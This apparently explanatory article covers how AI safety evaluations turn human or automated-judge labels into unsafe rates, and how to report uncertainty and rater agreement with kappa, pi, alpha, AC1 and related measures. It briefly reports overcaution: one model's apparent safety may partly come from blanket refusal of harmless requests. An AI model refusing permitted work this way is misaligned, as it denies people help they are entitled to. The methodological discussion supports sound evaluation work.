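# Rater agreement and statistical reporting in AI safety evaluations

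## How a safety evaluation turns judgements into a percentage

A safety evaluation of a large language model tests how often the model gives answers it should not. Evaluators send the model a set of prompts, many of them requests for dangerous or illegal help. People, or a second AI model acting as a judge, then label each answer. The result is usually a single number, the unsafe rate, which is the percentage of answers labelled unsafe. Developers publish these rates in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release, and compare them with the rates for earlier models.

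Common rules for producing these figures are new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". The comment period ran until March 2026.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model, B, is safer than its current model, A. It sends the same 200 prompts to both and collects one label, safe or unsafe, for every answer. Model A gives 24 unsafe answers (12%) and model B gives 14 (7%). The developer reports an improvement of 5 percentage points.

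A percentage point is the unit of difference between two percentages, so the fall from 12% to 7% is 5 points. In relative terms it is a fall of 42%, because 5 is 42% of 12. The relative figure also depends on whether one counts unsafe or safe answers. The share of safe answers rose from 88% to 93%, which is again 5 points but a relative rise of only 6%.

Evaluators must decide what a test should measure before choosing any prompts. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to define this precisely in advance and to state what the test leaves out. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance is mainly for tests of what models can do and does not cover adversarial testing, but this advice applies just as well to safety tests.

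AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a real example of prompt selection. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an official set of 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Three suppliers wrote the prompts. Some imitate a naive user who asks for harmful help outright, and others imitate a user who knows a little about getting around a model's safeguards. MLCommons keeps the official set secret so that developers cannot tune their models to it.

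An unsafe rate depends on the prompts as well as the model. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes C-SafeQA, a Chinese benchmark with 538 plain prompts and 8,877 harder ones made from them using 21 methods of disguise. Four models answered all of the prompts. Their unsafe rates ran from 0.93% to 3.35% on the plain prompts and from 11.68% to 30.05% on the disguised ones. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it built one of its main test sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Model A's 12% likewise does not mean that 12% of its ordinary conversations go wrong.

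Next, the model answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, setting it to zero does not remove all the variation, because the way a provider batches requests can also change the output. The answers can also depend on the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation) and on any filters in the finished product. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models with neither, so their results describe the models alone rather than the products people use. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that safety instructions in its chat site's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

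AILuminate then uses a group of AI models to label the answers, because having people read every answer would be slow and hard to repeat. A fixed rule combines the models' verdicts on each answer into one. People label a small share of the answers as a check.

Such checks give very different results. Li and colleagues had people label 236 answers and compared several automated judges with them. The weakest judge matched the human label on 69% of the answers. The best, which used a written list of criteria for each prompt, matched on 95%. Even 95% leaves 11 of the 236 answers on which the judge and people differ, about the size of the gap between 24 and 14. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), the automated labels matched those of one human rater on 72 of 105 answers, or 68.6%. They matched on 67 of the 74 answers that the rater had called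 compliance, refusal or a request for clarification, but on only 5 of the other 31. Because there was only one rater, it is unclear whether the judge was wrong on the 26 mismatches among those 31 or whether people would have disagreed on them as well.

When an item (one prompt and its answer) has several labels, the evaluator has to merge them. The simplest rule is a majority vote, which MLCommons used, with three raters per item, for the data on which it trained its judges. The vote gives an item the same label whether all three raters agree or split two to one, so the published rate does not show the split. Suppose 6 of model A's 24 unsafe labels rest on two-to-one votes. If one rater in the majority changed their mind on each of those items, A's rate would fall from 12% to 9%. Yang and colleagues keep some of this information by labelling unresolved items "disputed".

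The last step is to divide the number of unsafe answers by the total number of answers. The result depends partly on how the evaluator counts empty answers. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) uses four labels and puts empty answers under "indeterminate". An evaluator who has only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" must give empty answers one of those labels or leave them out. If 10 of model A's 200 answers were empty, counting them as safe would give 24 unsafe answers out of 200, or 12%, while leaving them out would give 24 out of 190, or 12.6%.

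Some evaluators turn the rate into a grade. AILuminate divides a model's unsafe rate by that of a reference system and awards "Good" for any ratio between 0.5 and 1.5. If model A were the reference, model B's ratio would be 0.58 and both models would be "Good", so the grades would not show the developer's 5-point difference.

### What the labels record

A safety label describes the answer, so a request for bomb-making instructions followed by a refusal is a safe item, while an innocent-looking question can produce an unsafe one. Yang and colleagues base their benchmark on this distinction and apply it strictly. For example, they label even a faithful translation of a harmful text unsafe, unless the answer clearly sets the text in a critical or protective context.

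Evaluators disagree on how to score a refusal. Under most safety labels, a refusal counts as safe. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a benchmark about dangers in daily life, marks a bare refusal of a risky request as incorrect, because the model should have named and explained the risk. Li and colleagues score usefulness separately from safety, on a scale from 0 to 3, and give a bare refusal a 1.

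A label can also record a degree of harm. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of models that write out their reasoning before they answer, scores severity from 1 to 5 and uses a threshold to convert each score to safe or unsafe. Moving the threshold changes the unsafe rate even though the answers and scores stay the same. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) applies a seven-point scale twice, once for a generic user and once taking a particular user's profile into account. Advice on fasting, for instance, might be harmless to most users but dangerous to one with an eating disorder.

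When the prompts are deliberate attacks, evaluators often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour. The result depends on whether they count single attempts or sets of attempts. In one of OpenAI's tests, the attacker gets several attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. If attempts were independent, a model that fails on 7% of single attempts would have a 52% chance of failing at least once in ten.

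Factuality evaluations follow the same steps with other labels. For short questions with a known answer, the usual labels are correct, incorrect and not attempted, which covers responses such as "I don't know". On 200 questions, a cautious model might give 120 correct answers and 40 incorrect ones, and leave 40 not attempted, while a bolder model answers everything and gets 140 right and 60 wrong. The bolder model has the higher share of correct answers (70% against 60%), but the cautious model is right more often when it does answer (75% against 70%). If the score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, both models score 80. Anthropic describes a real case in which Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the error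 bars.

A long answer can contain both true and false statements, so raters split it into separate claims and label each one as supported or unsupported by a reference text. The item being scored is then a claim rather than a whole answer. An answer with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim scores 90%, though a reader would still come away with an error. "Supported" means only that the reference text backs the claim, so a claim that repeats a mistake in that text still counts as supported.

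### Where the 5 points could mislead

Ghosh and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty in their scores: the choice of prompts, errors by the judge, and random variation in the model's answers. In their experience, the judge's errors were the largest source. They built the judge to rarely miss an unsafe answer, which meant accepting many false alarms, so they expect it to overstate unsafe rates. The following list for models A and B adds two more sources.

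- Raters disagree. Another group with the same instructions might have marked 18 or 30 of model A's answers as unsafe. Measures such as Cohen's kappa express how far agreement exceeds the level expected from chance.
- The judge errs. One that wrongly flags 3% of safe answers would add five or six false alarms to each model's count.
- Another 200 prompts would have given another rate.
- The models answer differently on each run, so a repeat with the same prompts might give 21 and 17 instead of 24 and 14.
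- The labels may not capture safety. Model B may have reached 7% by refusing more often, harmless requests included.

An evaluation's result depends partly on which prompts it happens to include, and statisticians treat this as a sampling problem. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) describes the prompts as a sample from an imagined "question universe". The value of interest is the rate over that whole universe, and the observed 12% is an estimate of it.

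The standard error is how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value because of sampling. For model A it is about 2.3 percentage points, and using four times as many prompts would halve it.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that includes the true value in 95% of repetitions. Anthropic calculates it as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives about 7.5% to 16.5% for model A. The interval accounts for chance in the prompts and in the model's answers, but a judge that always errs in the same direction would shift the whole interval without widening it to reflect the error.

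The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally unsafe. A simple test that ignores the shared prompts gives about 0.09 for 24 against 14, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 9 times in 100. Because the calculation assumes that the models are equally unsafe, 9% is not the probability that they are. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, adds that a p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect or the precision of an estimate, so he wants confidence intervals reported.

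A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives consistent results. If the same raters relabelled model A's 200 answers a month later and changed 4 labels, the two sets of labels would match on 98% of the answers.

Validity means that a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. If raters are told that any answer naming a drug is unsafe, they might agree on 198 of 200 answers and still count a pharmacist's warning about an overdose as a failure. High agreement can come from oversimplified guidelines, as James points out. Raters can also disagree because an answer really is ambiguous.

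More prompts and more raters can make a rate steadier without making it valid. Li and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B had consistently low unsafe rates, but its usefulness scores were mostly below 1.5 out of 3, and they suspect that part of its apparent safety comes from blanket refusal. They also picked out three models whose overall unsafe rates were between 18.6% and 20.9%, but whose rates on prompts about radiological and nuclear dangers ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. Someone who cared mainly about that hazard would learn very little from the overall figure, however many prompts it was based on.

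## Cohen's kappa and the other measures of agreement

Suppose that two people, rater 1 and rater 2, label model A's 200 answers without consulting each other. They give these labels:

| | Rater 2: unsafe | Rater 2: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: unsafe | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| Rater 1: safe | 6 | 166 | 172 |
| Total | 24 | 176 | 200 |

Rater 1's labels give model A an unsafe rate of 14%, and rater 2's give it 12%, the rate the developer reported. The raters disagree on 16 answers, but the two rates are close because many of the disagreements cancel out. Only rater 1 labeled 10 of those answers unsafe, and only rater 2 labeled the other 6 unsafe, so their unsafe counts differ by just 4. Measures of agreement therefore compare the labels answer by answer.

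The simplest measure is observed agreement, or Po, the share of items that both raters gave the same label. Here it is (18 + 166) / 200 = 0.92.

### Why 92% flatters the raters

Both raters label most answers safe, so they would often agree by chance. Someone who labelled all 200 answers safe without reading them would agree with rater 1 on 172, or 86%.

*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of agreement measures in language research, gives two reasons why observed agreement is a poor basis for comparing studies. One is that the agreement expected by chance depends on the number of labels. Two raters who pick at random between two equally likely labels match half the time, but with three labels they match only a third of the time. If a developer split "unsafe" into "mildly unsafe" and "severely unsafe", observed agreement would probably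 fall even if the raters were just as careful.

The other reason is that raters may use one label much more than the rest. If two raters each give one label to 95% of items and another to 5%, they would match on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance. *Measurement in Health and Disease* describes a review of caesarean sections in which pairs of observers agreed on 60% to 82.5% of cases. If the observers had each called 80% of the operations appropriate, they would have agreed on 68% by chance. The review gave only the percentage agreement, so a reader could not tell how much of it was due to chance.

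### Cohen's kappa

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure that accounts for chance agreement, now known as Cohen's kappa. It uses the expected agreement, Pe, which is how often the raters would match if each kept their own label rates but chose labels without regard to the answer. Rater 1 labels 14% of answers "unsafe" and rater 2 labels 12% "unsafe". By chance, they would both say "unsafe" on 0.14 × 0.12 = 1.7% of answers and both say "safe" on 0.86 × 0.88 = 75.7%, so Pe = 0.774. With more than two labels, Pe is still the product of the two raters' rates for each label, added up over all the labels.

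Chance therefore accounts for about 155 matches out of 200, which leaves room for about 45 more. The raters actually matched on 184 answers, about 29 more than chance would produce. Kappa is the share of the available room that they filled, 29 out of 45, or 0.65. In terms of proportions:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.92 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) = 0.65

Kappa is 1 if the raters match on every item, 0 if they match as often as expected by chance, and negative if they match less often than that. The person who labels everything safe gets a kappa of 0 with rater 1, because their observed and expected agreement are both 86%.

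Kappa's expected agreement is a baseline calculated from the label rates, and using it does not assume that real raters guess. A kappa of 0.65 does not mean that 65% of the labels are correct, or that the raters guessed on the other 35%. The baseline tends to make kappa low when one label is rare, as "unsafe" usually is, so alternatives such as Gwet's AC1 calculate chance agreement differently.

### How precise is a kappa of 0.65?

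Another 200 answers would have given a somewhat different kappa. Cohen's 1960 paper has a simple approximation for the standard error:

standard error = √(Po × (1 − Po) / N) / (1 − Pe)

The square root is the standard error of the observed agreement, which is 0.019 here. Dividing it by 0.226 gives a standard error of 0.085 for kappa, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.81.

This formula is slightly wrong. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, showed that it rests on contradictory assumptions and generally overestimates the standard error. In their example of 200 cases and three categories, kappa is 0.43 and the corrected standard error is 0.054 instead of 0.062. Their formula uses every cell of the table, and for model A it gives a standard error of 0.081 and an interval of about 0.49 to 0.81. The simple version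 is good enough for a check by hand. With either formula, the interval spans about a third of the range from 0 to 1, and halving its width would take about 800 answers with two labels each.

The interval accounts for the uncertainty from sampling answers but not from choosing raters. A different pair of raters might have reached 0.5 or 0.8 on the same 200 answers, and one pair's labels aren't enough to estimate how likely that is.

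Some studies report a p-value for the hypothesis that kappa is zero. Artstein and Poesio quote Cohen's view that such a test is "trivial", since people expect a measurement to do far more than beat chance. Model A's kappa is about eight standard errors above zero, which rules out random labelling but little else. With enough items, a kappa far too low for practical use would also pass the test.

### Two raters with different standards

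Scott's pi, five years older than kappa, uses the same formula but a different Pe. It assumes that both raters share one set of label rates and estimates those rates by pooling all the labels. Raters 1 and 2 used "unsafe" for 52 of their 400 labels, or 13%. Expected agreement is then 0.13² + 0.87² = 0.774, and pi is 0.646, compared with 0.647 for kappa.

The gap between kappa and pi is larger when one rater is much stricter than the other. Suppose rater 1 had called 40 answers unsafe and rater 2 only 10, all of them among rater 1's 40. Observed agreement would be 85%, kappa would be 0.35 and pi would be 0.31.

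Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, consider this fault serious enough to rule out kappa as a measure of whether data are reliable. The two raters clearly have different ideas of what counts as unsafe. But kappa's expected agreement is calculated from each rater's own habits, so it is lower for these two, and part of their disagreement counts as normal.

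Artstein and Poesio think the choice of measure depends on what one wants to know. If one person labels most of the data and a second person checks a sample, the question is whether other raters would reproduce the labels. This is less likely when raters differ in strictness, so Artstein and Poesio recommend pi or a similar measure. They see a use for kappa in judging how far to trust the labels on which two particular raters agree. For example, an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst will seldom give the same advice, but when both say "buy", that is better evidence than the same advice from two optimists.

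Evaluators who check a sample are usually in the first situation, so pi is the better default for them. Choosing between pi and kappa seldom changes the result much. Artstein and Poesio had to experiment a lot to construct an example in which the two fell on either side of 0.80, and even then the values were 0.7995 and 0.8013.

### Several raters, ordered labels and missing labels

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement when more than two raters label each item. Despite its name, it extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, because it calculates expected agreement from all the raters' labels pooled together. An item's observed agreement is the proportion of rater pairs that chose the same label. With three raters, an item scores 1 if they all agree and 1/3 if they split two to one, because only one of the three pairs matches. The general formula is the sum of n × (n − 1) over the labels, divided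 by K × (K − 1), where n is the number of raters who chose that label and K is the number of raters who labeled the item.

Suppose three raters label model A's answers. All three label 18 answers unsafe, and two of the three label another 6 unsafe, so the majority calls 24 unsafe, as before. Of the 176 answers that the majority calls safe, 12 have one dissenter. The 182 unanimous answers each score 1 and the 18 split answers each score 1/3, so the average item score is (182 + 18 × 1/3) / 200 = 0.94. The raters used "unsafe" for 78 of their 600 labels, again 13%, so expected agreement is 0.774 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.73. Reporting kappa alongside the majority-vote rate of 12% gives readers some idea of how many votes were split. As James notes, Fleiss' kappa requires every item to have the same number of labels.

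All of these measures treat every disagreement as equally serious. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, though, a 4 against a 5 is a near miss and a 1 against a 5 is not. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives each pair of labels a weight for how far apart they are:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed weight) / (average expected weight)

Matching labels have a weight of 0. With linear weights, a two-step disagreement counts twice as much as a one-step disagreement, and with quadratic weights it counts four times as much.

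The choice of weights can change kappa a great deal. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) reports the diagnoses that two neurologists made from the records of 149 patients in Winnipeg. The neurologists used four categories, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or absent. They chose the same category for 64 patients (43%) and neighbouring categories for another 64. For these diagnoses, the ordinary kappa is 0.21, the linear weighted kappa is 0.38 and the quadratic weighted kappa is 0.52. Readers can therefore learn little from a weighted kappa reported without its weights.

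Krippendorff's alpha can be used with any number of raters, any kind of scale and incomplete data. It counts disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement)

To compute Krippendorff's alpha, the evaluator chooses a rule for how much each pair of labels disagrees. For unordered labels, the disagreement is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. For numerical scores, it is the squared difference. When labels are missing, alpha uses the pairs that remain, so it suits projects in which many raters each label only some of the answers. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example with four observers and 12 items, where 7 of the 48 possible labels are missing. One item has only one label, which is dropped because there is nothing to compare it with. The other 40 labels give an alpha of 0.743 if the categories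 have no order, 0.815 if they are ranks and 0.849 if they are numbers with equal steps.

According to James, alpha is mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two raters give unordered labels and none are missing. That is incorrect. Hayes and Krippendorff state that this version of alpha approaches Scott's pi as the amount of data grows, and Artstein and Poesio derive the same result. Alpha pools the raters' labels as pi does and adds a correction for small samples. For two raters and N items:

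alpha = pi + (1 − pi) / (2N)

Another of Krippendorff's examples, with two observers and only ten items, shows the difference. Alpha is 0.095, kappa is 0.091 and pi is 0.048. For model A, with 200 items, all three measures round to 0.65. For the strict and the lenient rater, alpha is 0.32, which is closer to pi (0.31) than to kappa (0.35). More answers in the same proportions would bring alpha even closer to pi, but not to kappa. The mistake will rarely change a published figure by much. It matters mainly to someone who chooses alpha because it counts differences in strictness as disagreement, which kappa does only in part.

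### Numerical scores and the intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, such as a usefulness rating, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. It is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between items:

intraclass correlation = (variance between items) / (variance between items + variance within items)

The variance within items is the spread of the scores that different raters give to the same item. If it equals the variance between items, the intraclass correlation (ICC) of a single rater's score is 0.5. Averaging four raters cuts the variance within items to a quarter, so the ICC of the average is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Both values are correct for the same data, so a report that gives only "ICC = 0.8" leaves it unclear whether one rater is reliable or only the average of several.

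James lists six common variants. Half are for single scores and half for averages, and they differ in whether the raters represent a larger group and whether a constant difference between raters lowers the result. Suppose one rater scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. A variant that measures only consistency gives 1, because both raters put the answers in the same order with the same gaps. A variant that measures how closely the scores themselves match gives 0.77. The choice matters if the developer then applies a threshold, such as calling every answer scored 4 or higher unsafe, because the second rater would flag two of these answers and the first only one.

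Like kappa, an intraclass correlation needs a confidence interval, and authors often leave it out. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Liu, Hong and Tong (2026) reviewed articles on repeated measurements in the brain-imaging journal *NeuroImage* from 2022 to 2024. They found 21 that calculated intraclass correlations and drew conclusions from them. By their count only five gave intervals, though their table marks six. Ten had neither an interval nor a significance test.

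Eleven articles gave enough detail for Liu and colleagues to recheck conclusions such as that a measure had "good" reliability or was more reliable than another. Of 283 such conclusions, 123 (43%) had enough data to support them. The other 160 may still be true. Liu and colleagues also lacked the original data, so in some comparisons they had to assume that two measures taken on the same people were unrelated, which made the check stricter than necessary. One article supplied 94 of the 283. The review still shows that a difference between two coefficients can easily be noise. With 28 people measured twice, 0.95 is significantly higher than 0.85 (p = 0.04), but 0.75 is not significantly higher than 0.65 (p = 0.47). The review covers one journal in another field, so it provides no direct evidence about safety evaluations.

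### Is 0.65 good enough?

Many researchers interpret kappa with a scale from Landis and Koch's paper. On this scale, a kappa below 0 is "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch wanted to discuss agreement between neurologists' diagnoses in consistent terms. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and gave no evidence for them.

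On this scale, model A's raters have "substantial" agreement. With 200 answers, their interval runs from "moderate" to the bottom of "almost perfect", so any of the three descriptions could be right. The description of the neurologists' agreement also varies, from "fair" with ordinary kappa or linear weights to "moderate" with quadratic weights.

Artstein and Poesio describe a stricter convention from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, in which values above 0.8 are reliable and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow only tentative conclusions. Krippendorff, who proposed it in 1980, later called even 0.8 a fairly low standard. By this convention, 0.65 is too low for even a tentative conclusion, although it counts as "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

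There is still a case for thresholds. AgreeStat, which sells a handbook on agreement measures, says that researchers with long experience of kappa have found Landis and Koch's scale useful. Fixing a threshold in advance also stops a developer from deciding what is acceptable after seeing the result.

However, James cites critics who find fixed thresholds too rigid for complex or subjective tasks and would rather compare a result with the agreement reached when the same labelling is repeated. According to a review of 591 language datasets, which he also cites, many papers report such coefficients without considering how rare the labels are, how many items there were or how expert the raters were. All three affect what a given value means, and a universal cut-off does not account for them.

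These objections apply mostly to universal cut-offs and to the adjectives, and less to a minimum that a developer sets for one task, with a named measure, and compares with the whole interval. Hayes and Krippendorff made a similar comparison for five observers who rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles, with an alpha of 0.76. By repeatedly resampling the data, they estimated a 1% chance that the true value was below 0.70 and a 95% chance that it was below 0.80. The ratings would therefore pass a minimum of 0.70 and fail one of 0.80. Those percentages are probably too confident, because the method treats several pairs of ratings of the same article as separate evidence. A developer who required at least 0.60 for model A could not say that the raters had met it, since the interval starts below 0.50.

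An automated judge can be right more often than two raters agree, although people sometimes treat agreement as a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose every item has a true label and each rater independently gets a random 10% of items wrong. The raters will agree on 82% of items, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. A perfect judge would be right on every item but would match either rater on only 90%, so the raters' mistakes would limit its measured score to 90% if one rater's labels served as the answer key.

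The ceiling argument looks more plausible for questions of opinion, where there may be no true label beyond what people think. Even on those questions, a judge that always gave the majority's label would match a randomly chosen rater at least as often as two randomly chosen raters match each other.

Agreement is also a poor guide to how well a model will learn from the labels. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta (2008) in which models learned successfully from very unreliable labels as long as the disagreements followed no pattern, but patterned disagreements caused problems even when agreement was high. Artstein and Poesio accept this result but still want raters to reach an adequate level of agreement, because a model can learn a meaningless pattern.

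## Why kappa is low when unsafe answers are rare

Model A's two raters gave the same label to 92% of its answers and reached a kappa of 0.65. Other raters with 92% agreement can get a much higher or lower kappa, depending on how often they use each label. Suppose two raters label a balanced set of 200 answers, half of which each of them calls unsafe:

| Balanced set | Rater 2: unsafe | Rater 2: safe |
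|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: unsafe | 92 | 8 |
| Rater 1: safe | 8 | 92 |

They then label 200 answers from a safer model:

| Safer set | Rater 2: unsafe | Rater 2: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: unsafe | 2 | 8 |
| Rater 1: safe | 8 | 182 |

The raters agree on 184 of the 200 answers in each set, but kappa is 0.84 for the balanced set and 0.16 for the safer set. On Landis and Koch's scale, these values are "almost perfect" and "slight" agreement. Each rater flags 10 answers in the safer set, so both would report an unsafe rate of 5%, but only 2 answers are flagged by both.

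### How the label rates change kappa

Kappa falls because the expected agreement, Pe, rises. In the balanced set, each rater uses "unsafe" half the time, so chance would produce 100 matches. That leaves room for another 100, and the raters reached 84 of them. In the safer set, each rater calls 95% of answers safe, so Pe = 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905. Chance would produce 181 matches, which leaves room for only 19 more. The raters reached 3 of those 19, so kappa is 3/19, or 0.16.

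The effect is easier to see in terms of disagreement. If both raters call a share p of the answers unsafe, they would disagree by chance on 2p(1 − p) of them, and

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (2p(1 − p))

The observed disagreement is 8% in both sets, but the expected disagreement drops from 50% to 9.5%. With observed agreement held at 92%, kappa is 0.75 if each rater calls 20% of answers unsafe and 0.56 if each calls 10% unsafe. At 4% it is −0.04, because the two raters then never call the same answer unsafe.

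Feinstein and Cicchetti described this prevalence effect in a 1990 paper, *High agreement but low kappa*. They also described a second paradox, in which kappa goes up because the raters use a label at different rates. Suppose rater 1 alone had flagged all 16 disputed answers in the safer set. Rater 1 would then have 18 unsafe labels and rater 2 only 2, yet kappa would rise from 0.16 to 0.19, because expected agreement is lower when the raters' rates differ.

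This bias effect is larger when raters disagree more. Two raters who agree on 120 of 200 answers have a kappa of 0.20 if each flags 100 answers, but 0.31 if one flags 140 and the other 60. Scott's pi pools the raters' labels, so it is 0.20 in both cases, just as it stays at 0.16 in the earlier example.

### Is this a defect?

Kappa is arguably unfair to people who label rare events. Suppose each rater independently mislabels a random 4% of answers. If half of the answers are truly unsafe, the raters will produce almost exactly the balanced table, with a kappa of about 0.85. If only 1% are unsafe, they will produce almost exactly the table for the safer set, with a kappa of about 0.18. A developer who made its model safer would therefore see kappa fall even though the raters were just as accurate as before.

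But the low kappa in this example is also fair, because most of each rater's unsafe labels are wrong. If 1% of the 200 answers are truly unsafe, that is 2 answers, and an error rate of 4% adds about 8 false alarms for each rater. So about 8 of each rater's 10 unsafe labels are mistakes, even though the raters are as skilled as before.

Per-class agreement makes this visible by measuring agreement separately for each label:

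agreement on unsafe = 2 × (answers both raters flagged) / (rater 1's flags + rater 2's flags)

In the safer set, if one rater flags an answer as unsafe, there is only a 20% chance (4/20) that the other flagged it too. For safe labels, the chance of agreement is 96% (364/380). In the balanced set, it is 92% for both labels.

With two raters and two labels, Scott's pi equals the sum of the two per-class agreements minus 1, and kappa equals Scott's pi when the raters use the labels at the same rates. For the safer set, Scott's pi is 0.20 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.16. When nearly all answers are safe, agreement on safe answers must be close to 1, so kappa is slightly below the agreement on unsafe answers.

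Kappa is therefore a poor way to compare the skill of raters who worked on different sets of answers, but it is a reasonable guide to whether a second rater would flag the same answers as the first. This agreement matters a lot in a safety evaluation because the unsafe rate is calculated from the raters' flags.

### Prevalence-adjusted kappa and Gwet's AC1

Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa but assumes that the raters use all labels equally often. With two labels, expected agreement is always 0.5, and the formula reduces to 2 × Po − 1, where Po is observed agreement. Observed agreement is 92% in both sets, so PABAK is 0.84 for both. PABAK only puts observed agreement on a different scale, so reporting it alongside the 92% adds no information.

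The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, which rests on a different idea of chance. Gwet assumes that raters guess only on items they find hard, and he estimates the amount of guessing from the label rates. Guessing is at its highest when the labels split evenly and falls to zero when every item gets the same label. With two labels, if p is the share of all the raters' labels that are "unsafe":

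AC1 = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Pe = 2p(1 − p)

For the safer set, Pe is 0.095 under AC1 and 0.905 under kappa, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.91. AC1's expected agreement has the same formula as kappa's expected disagreement, so the two measures move in opposite directions as a label becomes rare.

The table below gives all of these measures for four pairs of raters who match on 184 of 200 answers. In the last row, each rater flags 8 answers and they have none in common.

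| | Kappa | Prevalence-adjusted kappa | AC1 | Agreement on unsafe | Agreement on safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Model A | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Safer set | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| No shared unsafe labels | −0.04 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

The main objection to AC1 is that it can be high even when raters label the rare class unreliably. AC1 is higher for the safer set than for the balanced one, although agreement on unsafe answers is far lower, and it is still 0.91 when the raters never flag the same answer. Someone who labeled all 200 answers in the safer set safe without reading them would have an AC1 of 0.95 with rater 1, compared with 0.91 for rater 2, who read them.

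Gwet's assumption about guessing is also questionable. Raters may find the few borderline answers in a mostly safe set very hard to label, and the label rates alone can't show whether they guessed on those answers.

Defenders of AC1 reply that it is meant to describe the labels as a whole. Two people who both call 182 harmless answers safe have mostly not agreed by luck, so it is misleading to attribute 181 of those matches to chance. Kappa is also unstable when a label is rare. If rater 2 had flagged two more of the answers that rater 1 flagged, kappa would have risen from 0.16 to 0.33, and AC1 from 0.91 to 0.92.

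The reply is fair for someone who will use all of the labels, for example to sort answers into safe and unsafe when most of them are easy. It does not help someone who wants to know whether the 5% labeled unsafe are actually unsafe. Reporting AC1 does little harm if agreement on the unsafe answers is reported too, but AC1 alone is misleading.

### Three studies from 2026

Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*, a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, published all four overall measures side by side. Two experts labelled 1,440 answers for safety, for whether the model had refused, and for the variety of Arabic it had used:

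| | Observed agreement | Kappa | Prevalence-adjusted kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 85.83% | 0.714 | 0.717 | 0.721 |
| Refusal or not | 90.83% | 0.669 | 0.817 | 0.873 |
| Variety of Arabic (six labels) | 98.12% | 0.419 | 0.977 | 0.981 |

The three tasks rank in the opposite order by kappa than by observed agreement. The models nearly always answered in Modern Standard Arabic, the final label for 1,418 of the 1,440 answers. Abdelnasser and colleagues attribute the low kappa for dialect labels to this imbalance. The experts disagreed on 27 answers, more than the 22 that ended up with a dialect label after a third person settled the disputes.

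Whether a low kappa matters depends on the claim. The 27 disputed answers out of 1,440 are too few to overturn the finding that the models rarely answer in dialect. The finding that one model, ALLaM, wrote 13 of the 15 Moroccan answers is less secure because it relies on the rare labels.

For safety, the measures give nearly the same value because Abdelnasser and colleagues deliberately chose a sample with many unsafe answers. About half the answers had been flagged by at least one automated judge, and 610 of the 1,440 (42%) were unsafe according to the final labels. This is a sensible way to get enough unsafe answers to study, but the kappa of 0.714 applies only to that sample. Across the whole benchmark, the judge that best matched the experts flagged between 4.4% and 19.8% of the three main models' answers. A random sample would have had fewer unsafe answers and probably more easy ones,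 so its kappa could have been quite different.

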